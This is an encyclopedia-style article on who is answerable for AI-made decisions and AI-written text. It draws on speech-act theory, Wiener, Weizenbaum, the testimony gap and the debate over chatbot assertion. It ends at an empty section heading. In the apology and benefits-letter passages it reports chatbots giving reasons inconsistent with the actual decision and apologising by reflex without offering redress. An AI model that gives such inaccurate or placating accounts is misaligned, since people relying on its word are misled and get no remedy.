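# Accountability for AI-made decisions and AI-written text

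## The argument, and how speaking normally makes a person answerable

Accountability for AI-made decisions and AI-written text is a subject in ethics, law and the philosophy of language. Accountability here means a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Between people, this is so ordinary that it rarely attracts notice. A landlord who breaks a promise can expect the tenant to complain, and an official who refuses a permit can expect the applicant to ask why. Organisations now hand some of their decisions and communication to AI systems, especially language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Synthetic text, meaning text that a language model produced and no person composed, reaches people as advice, promises, apologies and official reasons. Scholars disagree about whether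 anyone is answerable for such text, and about what institutions should do if nobody is.

In an invented case, a city benefits office uses an AI system to handle claims for housing support. The system reads a claimant's file, compares her bank records with the income limit and denies the claim. A language model in the same system then writes her a letter. She reads that the office has considered her circumstances carefully, that her income in March exceeded the limit, and that the office is sorry to disappoint her. But the money that arrived in March was her brother's repayment of an old loan, and she wants to know why the office counted it as income.

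It is hard to see whom the claimant should ask. The clerk who answers the telephone can see little beyond the letter. The clerk's manager chose the system but has never opened her file. One company sold the system and set it up to follow the office's rules, as the office described them. Another company built the language model and has never heard of her. Both companies are usually called developers. The office is called the deployer because it uses the system in dealing with others, and a user is anyone who gives the system instructions or reads its output. If she types her question into the chat window on the office's website, she will get an immediate, courteous reply, perhaps with an apology, but it may give a different reason from the one in the letter. All of these people and companies did something that led to the denial, but none of them considered her March income or wrote the sentence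 about it.

### The argument in steps

Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, gives the clearest recent statement of the problem in the essay *Words Without Consequence* (The Atlantic, February 2026). Roy asks what it means to have speech without a speaker. The argument runs as follows, with its background assumptions written out.

1. A person who tells someone something, promises something or apologises becomes answerable for it. The listener may ask for reasons, and may blame the speaker if the words prove false or empty.
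2. Listeners can rely on this partly because speakers have something to lose, such as a reputation, a job or a friendship.
3. Fluent words invite the listener to expect a responsible speaker, whatever produced the words.
4. An AI system cannot bear any loss for its words.
5. The people around the system could bear a loss, but responsibility spreads thinly over developers, deployers and users, and none of them carries much of it.
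6. Synthetic text therefore invites an expectation that often nobody meets.
7. As people grow used to this, the expectations that hold people to their word weaken as well.

These steps need different kinds of evidence. Step 3 is a claim about psychology that experiments can help test. Step 4 looks the safest, but it needs a careful reading because a developer can withdraw or retrain a model that misleads people, though the burden of doing so falls on the developer. Step 5 describes institutions, so it may be true in one country and false in another. A statute that required the benefits office to explain and correct every denial would make it largely false for benefits claims. Step 7 predicts how a whole society's habits will change. Someone could accept all the earlier steps and still doubt that people will hold their friends and doctors to lower standards because chatbots make empty promises.

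The argument also combines a claim about speech with a claim about decisions. The first is that nobody stands behind a machine's statements, which the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady call the testimony gap. The second is that a machine's decision can leave a responsibility gap, in which holding someone responsible seems appropriate but nobody meets the conditions for it. Either problem can occur alone. A bank's software can lower a customer's credit limit without notifying anyone, and a museum's chatbot can misstate the opening hours without deciding anything.

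Accountability for decisions and accountability for text are connected because a decision about a person normally comes with someone who gives reasons for it. If an official explains that the March deposit counted as income, the claimant knows exactly what to dispute and can come back with the loan agreement. In the invented case, one component of the system denied the claim and another wrote the explanation. Unless the office has taken care to connect the two, the reason in the letter may have little to do with what produced the denial. Human officials also invent reasons after the fact, but the claimant can press them, and they may contradict themselves, consult the file or give way.

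### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out this worry long before language models existed, in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, on which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn, he wrote, need not decide as its owners would have decided. In both cases, he warned, a man who throws the problem of his responsibility on the machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind", a passage that Roy also quotes.

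In Wiener's picture, responsibility returns to the person who tried to get rid of it, probably at a worse moment. Wiener also saw bureaus, armies and corporations as machines when they used people as "cogs and levers and rods", and he thought it mattered little that the parts were flesh and blood. A benefits office with no computers could send the same letter and pass the claimant along the same succession of people who cannot explain it. Some of the problems blamed on AI in this argument therefore come from large organisations, though AI may make these problems easier to create and more common.

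Wiener added, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), that people may not understand how a machine performed a task until long after it has finished. Their criticism, though possible in theory, may then come too late to be of use. A claimant might, for example, win her appeal only after losing her flat.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through his own program, ELIZA. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted some of the parts into a ready-made frame. For example, it could turn "You are very helpful" into "What makes you think I am very helpful". The title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA presents it as a program for studying communication between people and machines, and Jeff Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) corrects the usual story that he set out to build a chatbot. Weizenbaum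 made ELIZA's best-known script imitate a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist who hears about a boat trip can respond "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, and so supplies the understanding that the program lacks.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reported that his secretary, who had long watched him work on ELIZA and knew that it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) points out that later writers have often merged her with the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA he published, although the two may well have been different people. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote supports a weaker claim, because a secretary may want privacy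 from her employer without believing that the machine understands her, and Weizenbaum told his first-time subjects to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist. Still, it lends some support to step 3. People will treat a machine as a conversational partner while knowing what it is, so telling readers that they are dealing with an AI may not stop them from expecting a responsible speaker.

The 1966 paper already connected speech with decisions. Weizenbaum observed that important decisions increasingly depended on computer output. He likened the "ultimately responsible human interpreter" of that output to someone conversing with ELIZA, since both must judge how much credit it deserves, and warned that "a certain danger lurks there". He still assumed that a responsible human would read the output, but six years later he no longer did. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum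 (1972) described the target-selection systems of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games as patchworks that teams of programmers had put together over many years. Most of those programmers had left by the time the systems came into use, and he wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

Weizenbaum explained the loss with a memory of his father, who used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine a human author, infer that author's values and then agree or disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no such authors, so a critic had nothing to argue with. He did not think this was true of all computing. If a user rejected a result from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, and the program had made no error, then the user disagreed with a particular mathematical theory, which anyone could examine. This exception suggests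 that people can challenge a machine's output without finding a person behind it, so long as the output rests on a theory or rule they can inspect. A benefits calculation that follows published rules might qualify, but a denial from a trained model probably does not, because nobody has written down the model's workings as rules.

The 1972 article also seems to contradict itself. Weizenbaum announced that no human was responsible any longer, yet he accused policy makers of abdicating their responsibility and told computer scientists that they must answer for what they build. People can abdicate only a responsibility they have, so the accusation makes better sense if they had stopped accepting one that was still theirs, which is close to what Wiener thought. The difference affects the remedy, because an institution can compel people to accept a responsibility they are avoiding, but it would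 have to create one that nobody has.

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum went further and argued that people should never allow computers to make important decisions. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his argument, he distinguished deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement, and held that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. This objection is separate from the one about accountability, because a system that made wise and kind decisions could still leave the claimant with nobody to question.

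### What a speaker takes on

The argument so far relies on the idea that speaking makes a person answerable. The philosopher J. L. Austin explained how it could in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), where he pointed out that people often do something in saying something. A person who says "I bet", "I promise" or, at a wedding, "I do" is, in the right circumstances, betting, promising or marrying rather than describing those acts. Philosophers now call all acts done in this way speech acts, including asserting, ordering and apologising.

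Austin set out six conditions for such an act to work properly. There must be an accepted procedure with a certain effect, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry it out correctly and completely. Where the procedure calls for certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants must have them and must act accordingly afterwards. A breach of any of the first four conditions produces what Austin called a misfire, and the act is void. If a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, the couple is not married. A breach of either of the last two produces an abuse, in which the act takes place but is hollow. For example, someone who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has still made a promise.

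Austin insisted that an insincere promise still binds. He quoted a line from Euripides in which Hippolytus protests that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Austin remarked that treating a promise as an inward and spiritual act gives the cheat an excuse, however morally serious it sounds. He thought accuracy and morality both supported the plain saying that "our word is our bond". Insincere people are bound by their promises even though they lack the inner intention, so the lack of that intention in an AI system cannot by itself explain why its promises fail to bind.

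Roy classes chatbots' use of such words as an abuse, but on Austin's scheme it may be a misfire instead. An abuse requires a suitable person to have carried out the procedure, since otherwise no one has promised. If an AI system cannot be a party to a promise, its "I promise" fails the condition about appropriate persons and so misfires. Suppose the letter to the claimant ends with a promise to review her case within fourteen days. On the abuse reading, someone has made her a promise and is on the way to breaking it, whereas on the misfire reading she never had a promise. Austin's own examples also support a third reading. He noted in passing that a person can bet with a totalisator, the machine that takes bets at a racecourse, by putting a coin in a slot. The bet is valid, and the other party to it is the racecourse rather than the machine. On that model, the office has promised the review,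 provided it authorised the system to make promises for it.

Most of what a language model produces is statements, however, and for these the philosopher Robert Brandom's account in *Making It Explicit* (1994) is more useful. Brandom treats assertion as part of a practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. A speaker who asserts something becomes committed to it and to whatever follows from it. The speaker also claims to be entitled to that commitment, and must be ready to show that entitlement if reasonably challenged. Listeners may then repeat the claim and rely on it, and if challenged they may refer the challenger back to the original speaker. The speaker's private beliefs matter less in this account than what others may properly hold the speaker to.

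Such commitments cover what a speaker says, but not everything a listener infers from it. In *Meaning making with artificial agents*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) gives the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend whether it is raining. The friend says it is. If the listener concludes that the friend thinks they should take the umbrella, the friend can fairly deny having said so. But the friend is still committed to the claim that it is raining, and if it turns out to be dry outside, the friend was either lying or misinformed. Bender asks who or what is accountable in this way for a machine's utterances.

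An ordinary exchange at a pharmacy shows the whole sequence at work:

- **Claim.** A pharmacist hands over a bottle and tells a patient to take one tablet twice a day for fourteen days. This commits her to the dose and also to its consequences, among them that the patient needs twenty-eight tablets.
- **Challenge.** The patient looks at the label and sees that the bottle holds fourteen. He asks whether twice a day can be right.
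- **Reasons.** The pharmacist cannot fairly reply that this is merely what she said. She owes him grounds, so she fetches the prescription, and it reads "once a day".
- **Correction.** Her entitlement to the claim is gone, and she withdraws it. The withdrawal also affects people who never spoke to her. If the patient has already texted the dose to his daughter, the daughter was relying on the pharmacist's word through his, and she needs to hear the correction too.
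- **Repair.** The pharmacist apologises, changes the instructions on the label and records the mistake so that she or a colleague will not repeat it. Had the patient taken a double dose for a week, repair would have meant a good deal more, such as a call to his doctor and perhaps compensation.

The pharmacist owes all this to the patient she is speaking to. Suppose the next man in the queue takes the same medicine, overhears the wrong dose and doubles his own. He had some evidence that the dose was right, since pharmacists usually are. But she was not telling him anything. She had not looked at his prescription or asked what else he was taking, and he cannot complain, as the patient can, that she gave him her word. When you tell someone something, you invite that person to rely on you, and the invitation creates duties that merely publishing information does not.

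A language model can produce text to fit most of this sequence. It can state a dose, offer grounds when a user objects, and withdraw the statement with an apology. The resemblance fails at repair, which requires someone to ring the daughter, change the label or pay the compensation, and to remain concerned about the mistake next week. An AI agent, which takes actions as well as producing text, might place the call, but it could not pay compensation because it owns nothing.

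### Responsibility, accountability, answerability and liability

Writers on AI often use these four words interchangeably, which makes it easy to think that a remedy for one problem has also dealt with another. Responsibility is the broadest. If the pharmacist is responsible for the wrong dose, the mistake counts as hers, and it is appropriate to blame her or demand that she put things right. An excuse can reduce her responsibility or remove it, for example if a colleague swapped the prescriptions or someone threatened her.

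Answerability is the part of responsibility that means owing others reasons for what one said or did. The pharmacist became answerable to the patient when she told him the dose, and would have been answerable even if the dose had been correct. Accountability also requires someone with some power over the person who must answer. A professional regulator, for example, can demand an explanation from the pharmacist, judge it and suspend her licence. If no such body exists, or nobody reports the error, the person who made it may be responsible without being accountable in practice.

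Liability is a legal duty to compensate, to stop doing something or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. The company that owns the pharmacy may have to pay for the harm even though its directors hired carefully and trained their staff well. Conversely, a pharmacist who corrects herself before the patient swallows anything still owes him an explanation, but a court probably has nothing to award because there was no harm.

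In the case of the benefits letter, a court could order the office to pay the claimant what she should have received, which would settle its liability even if no one had told her why the March deposit counted against her. Or an official might reconstruct the whole calculation for her but have no authority to change the result. In Roy's argument, the steps about someone needing to have something to lose concern accountability and liability, while the claim that a speaker owes reasons concerns answerability. An institution could fully address one concern without addressing the other, and compensation is generally easier to arrange than an explanation.

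### Words with more than one speaker

The pharmacist chooses the words, says them and is answerable for them. Different people often do these things, so an argument that compared AI only with this kind of conversation would also count against much human speech. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose position they express and who is committed to what they say.

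These roles often separate in daily life. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) examines a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann speaks the words, but her telling holds Don accountable as their author. People also separate the roles on purpose, so that they can say things without answering for them. When Martin Bashir interviewed Diana, Princess of Wales, for television in 1995, he introduced delicate points with phrases such as "According to press reports". A teaching text from the Open University explains that this lets the interviewer make a sensitive or critical point while attributing it to someone else.

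Organisations separate the roles as a matter of routine, as the following cases show.

| Case | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist at the counter | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Pharmacist |
| Senator's ghostwritten speech | Senator | Ghostwriter | Senator |
| Press officer's statement | Press officer | Press officer and colleagues | Ministry |
| Form letter denying a benefit | Mailing software | An official, perhaps years earlier | Benefits office |
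| AI-written letter denying a benefit | Mailing software | Language model, if it can be an author | Benefits office, if anyone |

People hold a senator to a promise even if a ghostwriter wrote it, because the senator read the speech, chose to deliver it and will face the voters. A press officer may know nothing about a policy and may privately oppose it, yet a journalist who receives a false statement knows to blame the ministry. The form letter is the closest of these cases to an AI-written letter. Nobody wrote it for the particular claimant, possibly nobody read it before it went out, and its "we" is a convention. People have received form letters for a long time and complain about them with some justice, but they usually still accept that someone sent them.

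The lack of a human author at the moment of writing therefore cannot be what is wrong with synthetic text. The more defensible difference is what the principal knew beforehand. An official read every sentence of the form letter before the office adopted it, so the office had accepted everything the letter could tell a claimant, apart from the names and figures in the blanks. A language model composes sentences that no one at the office has seen. Bender makes a similar contrast. A "No parking" sign is only a piece of metal, but it carries the intentions of the people who put it up, and a calculator can still reasonably count as carrying its makers' intention to give correct answers. But no person or organisation controls the specific content of open-ended generation, and she asks who would want to be accountable for it. An organisation can be accountable without wanting to be, though, as ministries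 often are for their press officers.

Goffman's roles can also connect the claim about speech to the claim about decisions. The anthropologist Paul Kockelman has proposed extending them from talk to all human action, and Jack Sidnell takes up this proposal in *Reframing Footing*. We can then ask who carried out a decision, who worked it out and whose decision it was, as we can for a sentence. In the benefits case, the payment software carried out the denial and the AI system worked it out. The office looks like the principal of both the denial and the letter, because it adopted the system and both went out under its name. But a principal in the full sense has to be able to do what the pharmacist did when the patient counted his tablets, and the office may have nobody who can explain the March deposit or has the authority to correct the mistake.

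## Whether a language model's output is an assertion or testimony

The letter to the benefits claimant includes the sentence "Your income in March exceeded the limit." If a clerk had written it, the sentence would be an assertion. It would also be testimony, because the clerk would be inviting her to believe it on the office's word. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the sentence is either of these when a language model produced it. The disagreement matters for accountability because, on Brandom's account, an assertion carries a duty to give reasons. If nobody has asserted anything to the claimant, it is unclear who owes her reasons.

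### A speaker whom the reader supplies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, makes the best-known case against treating such text as speech. It describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without any intention to communicate or any idea of what the reader knows. People still take fluent text in their own language as a message from a person or group who is accountable for it. The reader therefore supplies the meaning and assumes there is a speaker, and synthetic text can enter a conversation with no one accountable for it.

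Bender (2026) argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that readers infer meaning rather than unpack it from the words. They consider what the author probably knows, what they share with the author and what the author believes about the audience, and then work out what the author must have been trying to convey. Making sense of language therefore requires us to "imagine a mind behind the text". This method works reasonably well even when readers are wrong about the author, but it misleads them when there is no author, because they apply it anyway. If this is right, ELIZA's users could be misled just by reading its replies the way they read everything else, without believing that the program understood them.

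*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) makes the claim about accountability most bluntly, describing chatbots as producing text that "actually no one is accountable for". On automated decisions, however, Bender's encyclopedia article calls accountability harder to trace, "though no less present". The two statements are compatible if nobody is accountable for the text as its speaker, but the people who built and deployed the system are accountable for putting it in front of readers. The claimant could then blame the office for sending her an unreliable letter, but she could not require anyone to defend the sentence about March.

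Roy, by contrast, accepts that language models are linguistically competent and denies only that they are accountable. Bender's position depends partly on what models can do with language, so it would be weaker if a model could represent facts and keep track of meanings. Roy's position would still hold if a model understood every word, provided that the model had nothing to lose by being wrong.

### The testimony gap

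The fullest argument from responsibility comes from Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*. It has four steps.

1. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
2. Asserting something is an action, and whoever performs it is responsible for it.
3. A machine therefore cannot assert anything, so its output is not testimony.
4. Its output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it, meaning that the person accepts responsibility for its reliability.

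Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the first step, that machines are not responsible. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think we can hold a being responsible only if we can make sense of it feeling remorse or suffering punishment. People distinguish remorse from mere annoyance at the consequences partly by face and tone of voice, which they could not do with something that looked like a filing cabinet. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that this view is controversial, since it ties moral agency to having a certain kind of body. But the rest of the argument works equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

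The second step comes from Brandom, who gives the example of a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child does not grab a favourite toy and run. She does not understand what her words commit her to do and say, so she cannot really mean them. An adult who understands the commitment but fails to honour it can expect criticism, and a professional may face formal punishment.

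The fourth step creates a dilemma. Sparrow and Flenady write that the machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless someone vouches for them. But it may be unjust to hold a person to claims she had no means of verifying. They think people have overlooked this problem because somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine before the public uses it. For example, someone who relies on a pressure gauge is really relying on the people who made and tested it.

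Vouching is also a lasting burden. If challenged, a voucher can reply "the machine said so", but this is an excuse rather than a justification, and she must still give her reasons for trusting the machine. Her entitlement to vouch depends on how other people judge her qualifications, position and record, and they may later change their minds, as judges may depart from a precedent. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that the gap can be "only plastered over".

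They also use the argument to connect statements with decisions. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns machines that kill, but a machine that only listed targets would hardly be better if soldiers routinely attacked them. In that case, the machine's apparent decision is a statement that people act on without question. The benefits denial may work the same way if a clerk or a payment program simply acts on an output that puts the claimant's income above the limit.

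### Parrots and thermometers

Brandom gives the example of a parrot that has learned to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. A person who says the same words is committed to the thing being coloured and not green, but the parrot is committed to nothing. Brandom compares the parrot to a measuring instrument that labels things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks.

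Unlike the parrot, language models readily produce the further sentences about colour and green. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge this about ChatGPT, but reply that it cannot stop when a traffic light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to. The point about stopping is weak, because driverless cars, which they mention in their introduction, stop at red lights, and AI agents routinely act on the text they produce. The point about responsibility is stronger, but it only repeats the first step of the argument. The parrot example therefore illustrates their conclusion but gives anyone who doubts that step no new reason to accept it.

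Thermometers raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose a thermometer outside a window reads four degrees below zero, so its owner brings in her lemon tree. The thermometer is not responsible for anything, but its reading is an excellent reason to believe the tree is in danger. If reliability is enough to justify her belief, it is hard to see why a reliable language model would need anyone to answer for it.

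Sparrow and Flenady concede much of this. They report without objection Brandom's view that a listener may infer from a parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. They accept that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time and form beliefs based on them. They also accept that someone who vouches for a machine need not always be able to explain how it works, since it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed it to be reliable. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim that unvouched outputs are worthless as evidence, because a reliable output is evidence whether or not anyone has vouched for the machine.

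They could reply that the observer vouches. Suppose a walker finds an unmarked thermometer in a mountain hut, tests it in melting snow and under her tongue, and decides to trust it. She alone is responsible for what she then believes. But everyone who believes anything on evidence has this kind of responsibility. If vouching means no more than that, the fourth step is true but not specific to machines.

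Having evidence is still different from having someone's word. If a pharmacist tells a patient the wrong dose, the patient can complain that she told him it was right. Someone who overheard her in the queue had decent evidence too, but can't make that complaint. A reader who relies on output that nobody has vouched for is in the same position as the person who overheard. The output may well be accurate, but if it is wrong, the reader bears the loss and nobody owes them an explanation.

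Most readers also cannot test a language model as the walker tested the thermometer. A thermometer measures one quantity in the same way every time, so a test in the snow is good evidence about tomorrow's reading. A language model answers questions about tax law and about feeding tortoises in the same tone, but its accuracy on one subject may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the other. Users often never learn which answers were wrong. In practice they depend on someone else who has measured the model's reliability on questions like theirs, and that person's report is ordinary testimony. So Sparrow and Flenady seem right that trust in machines usually rests on trust in people, although this has more to do with how hard language models are to test than with what an assertion is.

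### A proof that carries its own check

Readers can test some AI-written text directly. Suppose an AI system produces a proof, hundreds of pages long, of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades. Nobody has yet followed all of it, but the system wrote it in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms and earlier steps. A mathematician who doubts a step can run the checker herself instead of asking the author. Brandom requires a speaker to show entitlement to a claim when someone challenges it, but here the challenger can establish that entitlement without any speaker. It would be very odd if such a proof gave mathematicians no reason to believe the theorem until somebody agreed to take the blame for errors.

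People still have to vouch for some things. Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematicians who posed the conjecture intended. An error in one definition could result in a valid proof of something trivial. People who know the field therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line. Someone also has to make sure that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions and that the checker itself works, although many mathematicians share that last task because they use the same checker. If the system also writes a plain-English summary of the result, Lean cannot check it.

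Such a proof is a much stronger version of the exception that Weizenbaum made for Mathlab, whose results a critic could dispute by examining the theory behind them. Readers can partly check other kinds of text. A reader can redo a sum or look up a quotation, and the easier this is, the less she needs to take anyone's word for it. The benefits office could print its whole calculation, showing each deposit and the rule applied to it. The claimant would then see that the office had counted her brother's repayment as income. But she would still need a person with the authority to accept the loan agreement as proof that the repayment was not income, since checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

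### Degrees of assertion

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions. First, developers can train a model further so that its function is to produce true or informative text, and people keep using chatbots because the output is informative often enough. Second, chatbots move between what look like different speech acts, such as questions, warnings and stories. People accept false sentences in a story they asked for, but they call a false sentence in an answer a hallucination, and that complaint makes sense only if the output presented the falsehood as a fact. Third, chatbots behave much as people who assert things should. They produce defences and explanations of earlier statements, mostly avoid contradicting them, and produce retractions when a user shows that the statements were wrong.

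Williams and Bayne also take the objections seriously. Assertion may require understanding the words, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the listener thinks, and standing in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Chatbots probably do not fully meet any of these requirements.

Williams and Bayne therefore treat the ability to assert as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing more than making a noise, but she may not be fully asserting anything. They call this proto-assertion, and think that chatbots are capable of it in their own way. A model might partly understand "red" through the word's connections with other words, as a blind person can. It may also have something like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two LLaMA models, which found patterns of internal activity that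 tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity in one direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false.

This evidence counts against the view that language models only rearrange words, but it has little bearing on accountability. A toddler is gradually becoming answerable for what she says, and in the meantime her parents answer for much of it. A chatbot could come to understand far more, and be close to a full asserter in most respects, without ever being able to compensate anyone for a mistake, which is the ability that matters to someone it has misled.

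*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has had only its initial training fails the first requirement, because its outputs have the function of being probable rather than true. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second.

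On this account, as Williams and Bayne set it out, a speaker is open to sanctions only if other people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Chatbots plausibly meet the first condition, and some may meet the second, since developers use people's ratings to adjust them. To show why these two are not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting bad readings. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but this does not make its readings assertions, and pressing the button does not punish it.

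Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much else, including the ability to defend a reading or switch from reporting to storytelling. They argue that if an engineer added such abilities one by one, the intuition that it asserts nothing would fade. They may be right about assertion, but the added abilities seem less likely to make the thermometer subject to sanctions, because even if it could argue for its readings, it would be no worse off when people stopped believing them.

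The third condition may seem too strict for people, since a dying man who names his killer is certainly asserting something but has hardly any reputation left to protect. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that their condition concerns the kind of being that can assert, and that the man is a being for whom things can go well or badly. They suggest that an AI system would probably have to be conscious, or care about itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that the systems they discuss are conscious or care in this way. The second possibility is harder to dismiss for AI agents that pursue a goal for hours, but pursuing a goal does not show that a system is worse off when it fails. A chess program, for example, plays to win but is not harmed by losing. For now, when a chatbot loses credibility, the company that sells it bears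 the harm.

### Meaning and make-believe

The dispute can seem to depend on whether a language model's output means anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sorts arguments that it means nothing into three kinds. The premise of the first is that a word refers to a thing only if the right causal or social links connect the speaker's use of the word to the thing. The premise of the second is that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, and the premise of the third is that meaning depends on following conventions, which requires the ability to do otherwise.

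Those who think output can be meaningful with no intention behind it can answer at least the first kind. The name "Ouagadougou" appears in a model's output because many people have used it for a particular city, and the model's training text records their use. Mallory remarks that defenders of the causal view seldom explain why such a model is not connected to those causal links. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), go further and argue that theories of meaning and assertion are too closely tied to features of human communication and need to be more abstract.

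Even if they are right about meaning, it would not follow that anyone has asserted anything. Williams and Bayne point out that a person can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is meaningful and true, but the person is not vouching for it. A lecture by Bender (2026), *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, makes a similar distinction between the conventional meaning that a reader can get from grammar and vocabulary and the public commitments that someone takes on by using the words. The claimant can understand her letter, but she cannot find anyone who has taken on those commitments.

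Mallory accepts that the output is literally meaningless, but thinks that people who treat it as meaningful are usually engaging in make-believe rather than deluded. He draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that almost anything can be a prop in a game of make-believe. An actor could, for example, use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar. Some of these games convey facts. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, a user who asks Apple's assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso pretends that Siri is telling her something and learns the answer.

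Mallory's view explains Weizenbaum's secretary rather well. She could believe that ELIZA was a program while imagining a listener, though she could not rationally believe both that it was an intelligent being and that it was not. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a calculator, because on his view the chatbot is only a better prop. His view also raises a problem for accountability. People playing such a game can recognise, if asked, that it is a game. The claimant who opens a letter from the benefits office believes that the office is telling her something, so she is not pretending. A patient who does know that he is using a chatbot can still become ill from a wrong dose it led him to take, but the speaker who might have owed him an explanation is imaginary.

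### Apology

Apologies are the hardest case, because an apology is worth little unless someone is accountable for it. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) collects examples. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. The reply expressed sorrow, called losing money this way frustrating and spoke of wanting to "help make things right". The user had not mentioned what the earlier answer was about, and the reply offered better information next time but did not offer to repay the $130. In another example, a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, and the output attributed the choice to "a subconscious bias on my part".

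Magnus and colleagues measure these apologies against the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a categorical apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features. Well-chosen words could largely satisfy five of them. An apology can state the facts, name each harm instead of hiding a large one behind a small one, identify the moral principles at issue, address the victim as a moral agent, and reach her. The other seven require someone who accepts responsibility, has the standing to accept it, shares the principles, regrets the wrong unconditionally, commits to reform and redress, and has the right intentions and feelings.

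Ordinary human apologies often lack some of these features, and Smith offers them as an ideal rather than a test. Magnus and colleagues therefore add further arguments. Apologising is an act performed by speaking, and it requires regarding a wrong as one's own. A system does not do this by reproducing the word "I" from its training text. Apology also repairs a relationship between parties who recognise each other as moral agents. Finally, chatbots tend to produce apologies whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified, and if a person did that, her friends would soon stop taking her apologies seriously.

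They also argue that chatbots cannot sustain a relationship because many keep no record of earlier conversations. This reason is less likely to last because, as they note, better versions already keep records. A system that remembered a mistake and did not repeat it would be more useful, but in their view even this would not show that the earlier apology had expressed a decision to change.

Make-believe does not help with apologies either. Magnus and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that it works for statements, because a user who pretends that Siri is telling her something can learn a fact about Burkina Faso. But if she pretends that a chatbot is sorry, she learns only about the imaginary remorse of an imaginary speaker. Magnus and colleagues do allow one exception, for a system that apologised more strongly for graver mistakes and did not apologise when it had made none. A user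 could learn from its apologies that something had gone wrong, much as she learns the temperature from a thermometer, but nobody would have apologised to her.

Magnus and colleagues perhaps give too much weight to inner feeling. A hospital that operates on the wrong knee feels no sorrow as an institution, but patients can still tell a serious apology from an empty one. In a serious apology, someone with the standing to speak for the hospital admits the error, pays for a second operation and changes the procedure that allowed the error. The benefits letter ends with a statement that the office is sorry to disappoint the claimant. The model that produced those words cannot reopen her case, but the office can. Whether she has received an apology depends largely on whether the office will treat the words as its own.

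## Whether a company speaks through its chatbot

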